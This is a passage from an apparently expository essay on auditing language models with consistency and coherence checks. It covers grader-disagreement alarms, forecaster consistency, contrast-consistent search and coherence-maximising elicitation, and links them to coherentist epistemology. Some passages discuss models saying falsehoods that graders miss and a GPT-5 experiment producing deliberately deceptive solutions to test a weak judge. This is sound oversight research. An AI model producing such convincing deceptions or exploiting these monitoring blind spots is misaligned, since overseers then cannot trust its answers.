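When Leela searched eight times as many positions before answering, the number of failures fell only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. An algorithm that kept modifying positions to make Leela more inconsistent found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random sampling did, so a low failure rate may mean only that the auditor's method missed failures.

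### Counting errors from failures and passes

Failed checks can establish a minimum number of errors in a model's answers. Suppose an auditor finds five pairs of answers that break a rule, and no answer appears in more than one pair. Each pair contains at least one wrong answer, so the model has made at least five errors. If the same answer appears in all five pairs, it could be the only wrong one, and the auditor has proved only one error.

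Passing consistency checks, however many, does not put an upper limit on the number of false answers. If an auditor asks n yes-or-no questions that have no logical connection, all 2^n possible sets of answers are consistent, but only one is entirely true. With 20 questions, there are just over a million consistent sets.

Connecting the questions is of limited help. Suppose the auditor asks ten unrelated questions and also the opposite of each, such as "Is Lima the capital of Peru?" and "Is Lima not the capital of Peru?" There are then 2^10, or 1,024, consistent ways to answer all 20, including one that is entirely right and one that is entirely wrong. A model that passes all ten checks could have made any even number of errors from 0 to 20.

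A model that answered at random would pass each of these checks half the time, and all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. If a model passes all ten, the auditor can be fairly sure it isn't guessing, but its answers may still be consistently wrong.

Some rules are easier to pass by luck than others. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measure this by the share of possible answers that satisfy the rule. "If A is true, so is B" allows three of the four combinations of yes and no, so a model that guesses at random passes 75% of the time. They therefore rescale scores so that a model passing at the chance rate gets 0 and one passing every check gets 1. On that scale, a model that passes 80% of its if-then checks scores 0.2.

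### What disagreement between graders implies

Developers often use one model to grade another's work, but have nobody to check the grades. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) works out what logic alone can establish about the graders when the correct grades are unknown. Two graders that disagree about anything can't both be perfect, but two that agree about everything could share any score from zero to full marks.

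Disagreement can also show a limit on how accurate the graders are. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 answers as right or wrong, and they differ on 30. Exactly one grader is mistaken on each of those 30, so at least one of them made 15 or more mistakes and is at most 85% accurate. On each of the 70 answers where they agree, both could be right or both could be wrong.

An auditor who requires 90% accuracy can therefore raise an alarm without knowing any correct grade. Corrada-Emmanuel develops such alarms in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025). They give no false positives, meaning that whenever an alarm goes off, at least one grader must have fallen below the standard, but they don't identify which one.

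Sometimes the totals alone are enough. In one example, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers:

| Grader | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key would let both graders exceed 46% accuracy on all three verdicts, but the limit should be about 67%. If the first answer was better 6 times, the second was better 15 times, and 4 were ties, both graders could have been right at least two-thirds of the time on each verdict. No key lets both exceed two-thirds on all three, so the method still works, but the auditor would have to require higher accuracy before the check flagged a problem.

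The alarm also depends on there being a correct answer. Human experts who judged comparisons from the same benchmark agreed with each other only about 80% of the time, and some of the questions may have no single right answer.

An auditor can use agreement among graders to set bounds on their accuracy, but estimating it requires an assumption about how they make mistakes. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) assumed that classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, are more likely to be right when they agree. They combined this assumption with logical rules, such as that certain categories are mutually exclusive. On four data sets, their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy.

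Corrada-Emmanuel's *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) derives estimates for classifiers whose errors are independent. A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose three graders are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and each pair agrees on 68% of yes-or-no questions. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each has accuracy p,

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68.

The equation has two solutions, 0.8 and 0.2. To choose between them, the auditor must assume that the graders do better than chance. If the errors aren't independent, the algebra sometimes gives an impossible accuracy, such as one above 100%, so the auditor can tell that something is wrong. But if the graders are three copies of one model that always answer alike, the equation gives an accuracy of either 100% or 0%, and the auditor gets no such warning.

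### Inconsistent probabilities

A forecast of 70% isn't refuted when the event doesn't happen, so probabilities need a measure of error other than right or wrong. Forecasters commonly use squared error. They count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The average over many forecasts is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

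Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and not-A a probability of 0.6. These add up to 1.3, when they should add up to 1. Subtracting 0.15 from each gives 0.55 and 0.45.

| Forecasts for A and not-A | Total squared error if A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The corrected pair has a total error 0.045 lower than the original, whichever way A turns out. The same correction improves any inconsistent pair. If the forecasts add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each reduces the total error by e²/2. An auditor who knows nothing about A can therefore prove that the model's forecasts could have been better.

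The correction can still make one of the two forecasts worse. If A turns out to be true, lowering its forecast from 0.7 to 0.55 made that forecast less accurate. The pair improves only because the forecast for not-A improves by more than the forecast for A worsens.

Consistency doesn't prevent large errors either. Forecasts of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for not-A add up to 1, so they pass the check, but if A is false, their error is about two and a half times that of the inconsistent pair.

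Fixing one kind of inconsistency can also leave others unfixed. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for forecasts and found that in 10.9% of cases, the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Telling it to work out the opposite question first and answer both together cut this to 2.9%, but large disagreements between its answers to reworded questions became slightly more common, rising from 12.5% to 17.3%.

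### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

A consistent model can be badly wrong, but consistent models might still tend to be more accurate in practice. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), using forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a forecaster's probabilities. Once the outcomes were known, they compared this measure with the forecasters' Brier scores.

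A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Some questions came from forecasting websites and others from news articles.

| Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" is no more probable than A or B alone, nor too improbable given both | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Reworded questions get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
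| A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The overall correlations are encouraging, and slightly stronger than those between the Brier scores and the underlying models' error rates on a general knowledge exam. But the results depend heavily on which rule is checked. On the news questions, forecasters that did worse on the most obvious check, that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1, tended to be slightly more accurate.

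A possible explanation is that some rules are too easy to satisfy. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten rules without knowing anything. It fails the first rule in the table because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three rules it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy. The pattern was weaker on the website questions, where one of the three had a correlation of only 0.20.

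Paleka and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably better on other rules or on accuracy. This is compatible with the proof about squared error, which guarantees an improvement only for the pair as a whole. The guaranteed improvement is often tiny, such as 0.005 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. So even if consistency correlates with accuracy, making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate. This is a problem for methods that search for a model's knowledge by maximising consistency.

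### Why right answers agree, and how often wrong ones do

Accuracy produces consistency, since two correct answers to the same question will normally match. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate accuracy from consistency in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. They asked a model factual questions in several languages and checked whether its answers matched across languages. When the model answered directly, 49.8% of pairs of answers matched. When it worked through each question in many languages and combined the results, 74.1% matched, but its accuracy also rose.

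To see how much of the improvement came from accuracy, they divided the pairs into those with two right answers, one right answer and none. They then calculated what share of pairs would have matched if the sizes of these groups had changed but the rate of matching within each had not. That share was 68.1%, so greater accuracy explains about three-quarters of the improvement.

They count the other six points as a gain in consistency itself, which may be useful to someone who wants predictable answers but is less reassuring to an auditor. Right answers to the same question should nearly always match already, and a right answer shouldn't match a wrong one, so most of the extra matches are probably between wrong answers.

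How much an auditor can infer from consistency depends on how often consistent answers are wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured this for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from professional finance exams and financial reports. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as by rewording it, reordering the options or translating it, and compared the answers.

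| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| Wrong | 1,213 | 801 |

About 93% of right answers were consistent, but so were 60% of wrong ones. An answer had a 91% chance of being right before the check, 94% if it was consistent, and 66% if it was inconsistent. Failing the check was therefore much more informative than passing it, though an inconsistent answer was still more likely to be right than wrong.

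A stricter test would have helped little, because in 78% of the consistent but wrong cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Adding a second model would not have solved the problem either, because the two models made consistent errors on the same items about 3.5 times as often as Zhang and colleagues would have expected if the errors were independent.

Ranking models by consistency can place a less accurate model above a more accurate one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 models, which were asked each question 50 times per run. On difficult science questions, the full-sized GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its most common answer was right slightly less often, 48% of the time against 52%. Even when at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the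 most common one was wrong 48% of the time. Across all the models and tests, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive but varied from 0.20 to 0.59.

The relationship between consistency and accuracy can also change direction. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models' accuracy with how consistently they answer reworded questions. The correlation was 0.79 among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones, so the more consistent small models tended to be less accurate.

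### Applying a correlation to questions without answers

Researchers needed correct answers to find each of these correlations. Even *ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025), which scores models without reference translations, used an outside ranking to validate its scores. The researchers had models translate English paragraphs into another language and back three times, then measured how much the text had changed. The scores correlated at more than 0.7 with the ranking from a 2024 translation competition. Nobody could have told from the scores alone whether they measured translation skill, because a model that left every paragraph in English would have scored perfectly.

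A correlation between consistency and accuracy describes the models and questions that were studied. To apply it elsewhere, an auditor needs a reason to think that wrong answers to the new questions are about as inconsistent as wrong answers were in the original study. More consistency checks can't supply that reason, because the auditor doesn't know which of the new answers are wrong. A model could produce the same record of passes and failures whether its consistent answers were nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

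Paleka and colleagues faced this problem when they published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that will resolve in 2028. They suggest that the checks can already be used to compare forecasters, since less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate on questions that resolved in the summer of 2024. That may be right, but they tested only a few forecasters, and today's models are far more capable. The relationship was also found over a few months and may not hold over several years. Developers could weaken it by training models to pass the checks.

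Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the relationship again in each new field, on a small sample of questions with known answers, before relying on consistency there. For the invented model's account of its training, a suitable sample would be similar accounts from models whose training dates the auditor knows. Finance exams and election forecasts would be poor substitutes, because a developer may have trained the model to give a particular date.

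## Searching for a model's knowledge by maximising coherence

A consistency check tests the answers a model gives. Some researchers instead search for the most coherent set of answers they can get from a model, hoping that this set will match what the model knows. They call this unsupervised elicitation because it draws out knowledge without any correct answers to learn from. If it worked reliably, an auditor could use it on questions that have no answer key.

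### Contrast-consistent search

The early landmark is a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called contrast-consistent search. They worried that a model trained to imitate people would repeat their mistakes, and that a model trained to please people might learn to say false things its graders couldn't catch. Such a model might still keep track of the truth internally, since knowing what is true helps with many tasks. So they ignored what the model said and looked at its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads. Their method trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input:

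1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One member of this contrast pair is true and the other is false.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this normalisation, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word.
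4. Train the probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true.

If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of p⁺ and the "No" text a probability of p⁻, training tries to minimise the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the right-hand term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. The confidence loss wouldn't work alone, because a probe could minimise it by giving every statement a probability of 0.

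| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A confident "yes" and a confident "no" have the same loss, so a probe that gets every question right can have the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. Training can at best sort the questions into two groups, and somebody still has to decide which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment matched the correct answers better. They also described a method that could in principle decide without labels, using statements of the form "A and B".

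On ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. The model seemed to encode correct answers that it didn't give. But they also found that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

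They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that here finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. PCA makes no use of consistency, yet it scored 70.1%, which should have been a warning.

### Any feature will do

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy their consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies them perfectly. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could be 1 when the question contains an even number of letters. The proof takes four steps:

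1. Take a probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h for every question.
2. Its consistency loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.
3. Either h or 1 − h is 0, so the smaller of the two is 0 and the confidence loss is 0.
4. The total is 0, the lowest possible value, and the probe answers "yes" exactly when h = 1.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". Replacing these with 0.2 and 0.7 reverses its answer but leaves its consistency loss at 0.01. The confidence loss also stays the same, once it is corrected, as Farquhar and colleagues first did, to treat probabilities near 1 as being as confident as those near 0. Reversing a probe's answers to any selection of questions therefore leaves its total loss unchanged. With a hundred questions, all 2^100 sets of answers are equally good by this measure.

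The theorems don't show that training will find a probe for an irrelevant feature, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. A real probe can only compute a simple function of the activations, and the model may not represent that feature. Training will tend to find the most prominent feature the model does represent, and that could be truth. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether truth was the most prominent.

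They tested whether probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, could classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Without these words, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. With them, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA now mostly sorted the texts by their last word, and many of the contrast-consistent probes did so perfectly. A probe trained on correct answers still worked, so the information needed to classify the reviews was still present.

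Real data sets don't end in "Banana" or "Shed", so they tried a more natural prompt. They told the model that Alice was an expert on film reviews and added a sentence saying that she thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting whether the review itself was positive. With a model trained to follow instructions, the methods still worked when Alice's opinion appeared once, but not when she repeated it several times.

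In a subtler version, Alice never gave her opinion of the text in question. A few worked examples showed her sorting texts by topic and always getting it wrong when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting values, but almost half of them gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, while doing well on everything else. PCA mostly stayed accurate in this case.

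Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for their Alice results. When Alice's opinion is in the text, a probe could predict it just by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one she used, without having found anything like a model of Alice's mind.

Farquhar and colleagues still expect cleverer methods to have the same problem. More consistency rules would eliminate Banana and Shed. But a model that predicts internet text well probably represents what many kinds of people believe, including political parties, famous individuals and followers of various superstitions, and each of those sets of beliefs may satisfy the extra rules about as well as the model's own. This is the alternative systems objection, with the competing systems all inside one model. Burns had suggested that there would be few enough candidates to list them and pick out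 the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues think there could be a great many.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues look for coherence among a model's answers instead of in its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a model label a set of examples as true or false and then trains the model on its own labels. The method scores a set of labels in two ways.

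Mutual predictability is the sum, over all the examples, of

log P(this label | this example and all the other labelled examples).

Wen and colleagues calculate this score by showing the model every labelled example but one and measuring the probability it gives to the remaining label. They repeat this for each example and add up the results. The total is high if the labels all seem to follow one concept. This is close to C. I. Lewis's congruence, but Lewis asked whether the other statements raise a statement's probability, while this score measures how probable each label is given the others.

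They then subtract points for contradictions, which they identify using simple rules. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, and reply A can't be better than reply B while B is better than A.

In one example, the model has to label four claims as true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Labelling the pro-honesty and pro-code claims true and the other two false breaks no rules, and the labels predict each other. The opposite labels break no rules either. The method favours the sensible set because the model already associates "harmless" with honesty and "true" with claims like these. So unlike a contrast-consistent probe, the method can draw on what the model learned in training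 for some way to tell true from false.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so Wen and colleagues search step by step:

1. Label eight examples at random.
2. Pick another example, favouring those that share a rule with examples already labelled.
3. Give it the label the model finds most likely in view of the others, and change earlier labels if that resolves a contradiction.
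4. Keep the result if the score goes up. If the score goes down, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

Occasionally accepting a change that lowers coherence helps the search escape a poor set of early labels. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

They tested the method on Llama 3 models trained only to predict text. The table compares the accuracy of models trained on outside labels, models trained on their own labels, and contrast-consistent probes.

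| Task | Outside labels | Model's own labels | Contrast-consistent probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% | not tested |

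Wen and colleagues write that they at first thought these results were too good to be true. On the blog task, the search for coherence did far better than the human annotators, whose perfectly consistent answers were only 60% accurate. The result on the misconceptions task also matters, because a method that only found what most people say should have done badly on it.

Llama's training data may have included these public tests. Wen and colleagues reply that the untrained models scored little better than chance when asked directly, and that the method also worked on unpublished data. They used the method to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet to earn high scores from it. This assistant did about as well overall as one trained with human labels, better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. But the reward model was less accurate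 on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult tests, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on human labels reached 66%.

The method is known to fail in some cases. In one test, Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes any poem that mentions the sun and asked a model which of two poems was better. The method matched this person's preferences no better than chance. Nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involved the sun, and making the labels more coherent could not have added that preference. An auditor should expect the same result when the model doesn't already represent the true answer to a question.

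The search can also settle on giving every example the same label, which makes every label easy to predict. Without the rule against contradictions, this was rare on the misconceptions task but nearly always happened on the task of comparing replies. There, the search depended on a rule as basic as "A and B can't each be better than the other" to avoid a worthless answer with excellent mutual predictability.

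They also compared the method's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were scattered at random. The model did better with the method's labels. They suspect this is because those labels agree better with how the model understands the task. If so, the errors in them are probably mistakes the model makes consistently, which coherence can't remove.

### Coherence as probability

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why methods like this work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. To calculate that probability, they multiply the probability of one answer by the probability of a second given the first, then by the probability of a third given the first two, and so on. The order of the answers makes no difference if the model obeys the laws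 of probability, but real models obey them only roughly.

In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% are split evenly among four combinations: mustard or something else on burgers, with ketchup or something else on chips. Mayonnaise is then the least popular choice for either food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination.

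| Answers | Probability of the combination | Coherence | Mutual predictability (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on both | 30% | −1.74 | 0 |
| Mustard and ketchup | 17.5% | −2.51 | −2 |

The two scores agree here, but they can differ. If only 1% of people liked mayonnaise, its mutual predictability would still be 0, the highest possible score, because each answer would still guarantee the other. But its coherence would fall to −6.6, well below that of mustard and ketchup. Mutual predictability depends only on how well a story's answers predict each other, whereas Qiu and colleagues' measure also depends on how likely the story was.

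The score gives so much weight to how plausible each answer is on its own that the name "coherence" is a little misleading. Two unrelated statements that are each 90% likely score −0.30, far better than answering "mayonnaise" to both questions, though neither statement supports the other. An auditor who maximises this score is choosing the answers that the model rates most plausible as a set. That may be a good idea, but it relies on the model's plausibility ratings at least as much as on mutual support.

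Qiu and colleagues connect coherence to accuracy through description length. The more probable a set of answers is under the model, the fewer bits it takes to write the set down. Suppose a set takes L bits and somebody has checked N of its answers, chosen at random. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on the checked answers and the accuracy on all of them differ by at most

√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

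If L is 100 and δ is 5%, a thousand checked answers put the two within 32 percentage points of each other, and ten thousand put them within about 10 points. With no checked answers, N is zero and the formula gives no guarantee.

Qiu and colleagues' main result, Theorem 5.5, gives a lower bound on the accuracy of methods that trade off accuracy on the labelled questions against description length. The bound is highest when the model supplying the probabilities is as close as possible to the distribution that the correct answers come from. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available.

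Qiu and colleagues acknowledge how little the theorem proves. A method with the best lower bound on performance may not perform best. The theorem also concerns very unlikely, very bad outcomes, and they haven't compared coherence with rival methods in practice. Most important for an audit, the theorem assumes some labelled answers. They conjecture, with an informal argument, that searching for coherence alone can do as well because the model's training text takes the place of the labels.

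### A small model judging a large one

One of their experiments is closer to an audit. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote solutions to sets of about five related problems in applied mathematics. It tried to solve some sets honestly and was instructed to write wrong but convincing solutions to others. The judge was a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to follow the mathematics.

When the judge scored solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities than the honest ones. Qiu and colleagues then took the log-probability of each whole set and subtracted the log-probabilities of its members. The honest sets scored higher on this measure, which is the logarithm of Shogenji's coherence measure.

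This is a striking result for a measure that philosophers have mostly studied in theory. It suggests that how well answers fit together can give a weak judge information it can't get from single answers. But Qiu and colleagues plot the scores without giving an error rate, and they note that GPT-5 had been asked to deceive. A model that had learned to deceive might show different patterns in its answers.

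The experiment doesn't support their much bolder conclusion that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. Somebody who makes up five wrong solutions will probably make different mistakes, which won't fit together well, but five solutions built on the same mistake might fit together perfectly, as the invented model's three statements about its training do.

### When the search goes too far

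Searching harder for coherence doesn't always help. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model answer school mathematics problems, then repeatedly replace some of its answers with new ones based on the rest. After forty rounds, accuracy on separate questions rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. But in early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, inaccurate pattern. To prevent this, the researchers drew half of the new answers from the original model, uninfluenced by the accumulated answers.

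Another experiment shows what such a collapse can look like. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve questions about science and four from people in distress, and let it revise each answer in light of the others for 2,048 rounds. The science answers drifted towards the style of its answers to the people in distress. Asked how photosynthesis works, the model eventually described it as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike, but the one about photosynthesis was no better as an explanation. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the setting where the effect was clearest.

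Their remedies are to stop the search early, use fewer questions or accept less coherent answers. To find the right setting, they would watch for the point where accuracy or readability begins to fall. A person can judge readability by reading the answers, but needs to know some of the correct answers to tell when accuracy falls.

### Whether the search rests on foundations

Qiu and colleagues argue that the search can improve the model without labels because the supervision "is already embedded in the pretrained prior", meaning the probabilities the model starts with. The model learned these from an enormous amount of text, much of it by people who knew what they were writing about. The search amplifies a tendency towards truth that the model already had.

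Qiu and colleagues use this to answer the worry that a search for coherence might settle on a conspiracy theory. Most conspiracy theories conflict with much of what the model has read, so they start with low probabilities. The search can still go wrong if the model isn't truthful enough to begin with. Qiu and colleagues say it must be truthful enough, roughly, that the correct set of answers is more coherent than an average set drawn from the model.

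Without labels, that condition isn't enough. Suppose a model gives a popular myth a probability of 30%, the truth 20%, and fifty other stories 1% each. The truth takes 2.3 bits to describe and a story drawn from the model takes 4.3 on average, so the condition holds. But the myth takes only 1.7 bits, so a search for the most coherent story will choose it.

All this sounds a lot like weak foundationalism, with the pretrained probabilities giving each answer its initial credibility.

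A coherentist could object that the model's starting probabilities are just more of its beliefs. On that view, the search brings a few new answers into line with a vast existing system of beliefs, and no answer is supported independently of the rest. Qiu and colleagues compare the end of the search to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. This seems a fair description of the search.

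Maximising coherence doesn't explain why the result should be true. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that the model learned from text that tends to be accurate. A strict coherentist can't appeal to that, because it concerns where the model's probabilities came from rather than how they fit together. So the method looks foundationalist in its justification, even though its procedure is coherentist.

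The foundation is also limited to what the training text covers. That text may cover school mathematics and common misconceptions well, but it offers little on the invented model's cutoff date, because text written before a model finished training can't include the date it finished. At best it contains plans, or facts about earlier models. A search for the most coherent account of the model's training could easily settle on the date that best fits some other model.

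### Three stress tests

Canavan and colleagues think the usual tests make unsupervised methods look better than they are. In those tests, truth is the most prominent feature, about half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built data sets that each lack one of these properties. They then tested methods on Llama 3.1 models, including contrast-consistent search, PCA and a method similar to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute. In that method, the model repeatedly relabels examples after seeing its own earlier labels.

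Searching for coherence can pick out something more prominent than truth. Canavan and colleagues had a model choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, and added a remark attributing one of the two answers, picked at random, to a professor. Most methods' scores fell by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered scores by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two, presumably because models are less sensitive to these features.

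The results were worse for political statements from a fact-checking website, which were labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. The methods' outputs matched political leaning when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing. But nearly all the methods still produced outputs that matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct. The only exceptions were some combinations of many PCA probes.

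**Mostly true or mostly safe examples.** Someone looking for malicious code will usually have a lot of harmless code and very little malicious code. This imbalance is a problem for contrast pairs. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so normalisation may remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

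Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a malicious program. They measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing would score 50%. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only one method scored above 75%, and it had learned from separate labelled data. In mathematics, probes did worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected. But when all the solutions were incorrect, probes did as well as on balanced data, or better, even though the argument about normalisation implies they should have failed there too.

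**Questions with no answer.** The last data set mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a basic liberty. A good method would give confident scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this as the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. The share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of statement alike and approaches 100% if only the maths solutions get confident scores. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time. An auditor reading these scores would think the model knew the answers to political questions that have no correct answer.

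Some of these tests are rather artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and mathematics and politics are so different that some methods simply learned to separate the two. They also didn't test Wen and colleagues' full method, which might do better, or any method that retrains the model. The closest method they tested succeeded on one task where the others failed, which was to identify sexually explicit comments without confusing them with toxic ones. But like the others, it was overconfident about politics.

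### Why nobody would notice

The experimenters found every failure in these experiments because they had the right answers. Someone using the method in deployment wouldn't have them, which is why they would need the method. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method had found something other than the model's knowledge, it would keep producing confident labels until some disaster exposed the error.

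The problem wouldn't show up in the method's own score. A contrast-consistent probe for "Banana" has as low a loss as a perfect probe for truth, and labels that track politics can be as predictable as labels that track accuracy. Good results on a public benchmark wouldn't rule the problem out either, because the benchmark may lack the features that cause the method to fail on the real data.

Farquhar and colleagues offer one test that needs no correct answers. An auditor can plant a feature at random, as they did with the words "Banana" and "Shed", and see whether the method picks it up. If it does, the auditor knows not to trust the method, but a pass rules out only that one distraction. Most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tried would have passed if the planted feature had been verb tense, but would have failed when the text mentioned a professor.

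## Whether a model's statements express beliefs

Even a perfectly coherent set of answers might not express beliefs. Coherentism is a theory about what justifies beliefs, so an auditor who relies on it needs a reason to think the model's statements express beliefs. BonJour faced a similar problem with people.

He held that a person must have access to whatever justifies their beliefs. If a belief is justified by fitting with the person's other beliefs, they need a roughly correct idea of what those other beliefs are. But coherence can't justify that idea, because the person would have to rely on it to check whether it fits with their other beliefs.

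BonJour's solution was to presume that a person's picture of their own beliefs is approximately right. This is the doxastic presumption ("doxastic" means "about belief"). In *Reply to Moser*, BonJour (1988) accepted that coherence therefore shows only that a claim is likely to be true if the presumption is correct. The presumption covers the picture as a whole, so a person can still use coherence to settle whether they hold a particular belief, by checking it against the rest of the picture.

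BonJour argued that every theory of knowledge needs background assumptions. Moser (1988) replied in *How Not to Be a Coherentist* that BonJour couldn't consistently rely on an unjustified one, because he had rejected basic beliefs on the grounds that a judgement must be justified before it can justify anything else. Michael Williams, whom Hauptli quotes, suspected that presuming the picture to be right gave it some credibility of its own, which would make it a foundation.

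A coherence audit needs a presumption too. The transcript records what the model said, but the auditor has to presume that the statements are sincere, and stable enough that the model would give the same answers in another conversation or to a reworded question. The auditor can test stability by asking again. Sincerity is harder to test, because a model's assurance that it is sincere is another statement that might be insincere. So the audit's result is conditional, like BonJour's: if these statements express the model's beliefs, those beliefs cohere.

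An auditor could avoid presuming that a model's statements express beliefs by treating the statements like thermometer readings, which are useful if they vary with the truth. The probability theory about agreeing witnesses requires nothing more. But the auditor could then no longer appeal to coherentism, which is a theory of how beliefs are justified and doesn't apply to thermometer readings.

### What a model's internal states are for

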